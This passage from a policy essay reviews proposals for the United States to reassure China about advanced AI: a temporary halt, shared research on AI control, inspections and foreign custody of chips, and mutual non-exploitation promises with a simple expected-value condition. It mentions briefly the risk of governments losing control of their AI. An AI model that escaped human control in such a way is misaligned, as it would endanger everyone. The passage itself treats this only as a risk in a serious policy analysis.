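A halt also addresses the danger that even a perfectly restrained American government could lose control of its own AI, which would harm China along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would make this more likely because companies and governments would spend less time on safety. They also report that China, at least in public, does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, though it might start if it became convinced that the United States was.

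They doubt, however, that a halt could last. Governments would have to verify it, which means accepting intrusive monitoring. Even then, better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. And if the agreement collapsed after years of work on algorithms, AI might improve very suddenly, leaving little time to reassure anyone.

A temporary halt would fit well with a restraint package. It would give engineers time to develop secure chips that both governments control, and inspectors could practise on an agreement both sides wanted. Governments could also make their costly signals while the advantage was still in doubt, when an aggressor would give up less by imitating them. But a permanent and fully reliable halt would make most of the package unnecessary.

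The two countries could also share research on keeping AI under control, even without a halt. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think sharing AI safety research would signal cooperative aims. The signal would be weak, because even an aggressive government wants its rivals to keep control of their AI, but the research could still prevent a disaster.

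### Restraint as a grand strategy

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in another sense in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They mean a foreign policy that makes fewer military commitments abroad and concentrates on American economic strength. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, and that Chinese AI matters only if it threatens the American homeland. Washington could therefore rely less on export controls and other economic pressure.

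A government could adopt this policy without making any promise about a decisive advantage. It could bring its troops home and later use AI to overthrow a foreign government without sending them back. Conversely, it could keep its bases and alliances in Asia and still promise never to end China's independence.

Parts of the policy, such as a smaller American force near China's coast or fewer limits on trade, might reassure Beijing anyway. But Lonergan and Jensen also hope that drones can replace soldiers and make the armed forces cheaper. Replacing soldiers with drones could widen the gap in the war powers law that drone attacks have already exposed.

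### Whom should the package bind?

Private companies build the most advanced American AI, but only a government is likely to conquer another country. Patell and Guest therefore direct most of their measures at the government. Even if the companies remained independent, the government could buy what it needed from them, just as it buys most of its weapons from private manufacturers. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

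If the package covered only the government's own systems, officials could get around it by hiring a company whose models had no restrictions. Promises from companies would not prevent this, because companies can withdraw them and the government can change suppliers. A stronger version would legally require every large AI developer to accept the inspections and build respect for sovereignty into its models. It would also have to count companies' chips when setting what share of chips to place abroad, since companies own most of the relevant hardware.

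The inspections might matter most if the government lost control. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator at home. A dictator would have no reason to honour a president's pledge or ask Congress for permission. Foreign inspectors might at least notice that something had changed, and a foreign custodian could still refuse to return the chips.

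### One-sided or mutual promises

Patell and Guest focus on what the United States could do alone and leave open whether a mutual arrangement would allow stronger measures. It probably would, because the United States could promise not to exploit an advantage in exchange for China's promise not to attack or sabotage American AI. Mazarr's proposal includes a mutual promise not to attack.

A mutual promise could also appeal to an aggressive state that feared losing the race. Let $a$ be the chance that the state gains the advantage and $b$ the chance that its rival does. If each would exploit the other, and the danger of an earlier war is left aside, the state prefers limits on both when

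$$bV_B \geq aV_D.$$

With $V_B = 10$, $V_D = 8$ and a 25% chance of American success, an aggressive United States would accept mutual limits if it thought China had at least a 20% chance of succeeding. If it thought China's chance was only 10%, it would rather gamble. Mutual limits are therefore easiest to agree on while both countries think they could lose.

Commitments to restraint would be harder to enforce once one country had won the race to advanced AI. In most arms agreements, each side can respond to a violation by breaking its own promises, but that threat would do little to deter a state with a decisive advantage. China's commitments would also lack the backing of strong domestic institutions.

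An agreement between two countries might not be enough either. Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of catching up. A package designed to reassure China would not ease Russia's fears, much as the nuclear deal with Iran did not ease Israel's. Some measures, such as a law on first strikes that protected every country, would help reassure both, but others, such as joint control of chips, would become harder to manage with each additional government.

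Patell and Guest also worry that being able to make binding promises could invite unreasonable demands. If Washington showed that it could permanently limit its own AI, a rival might threaten war unless Washington also gave up its allies or its technological lead. A promise that covered only national survival would give Washington a clear limit on what to concede. Washington could pass a law on first strikes without asking Beijing for anything in return, but it would have little reason to put its chips abroad unless Beijing gave up something of similar value.
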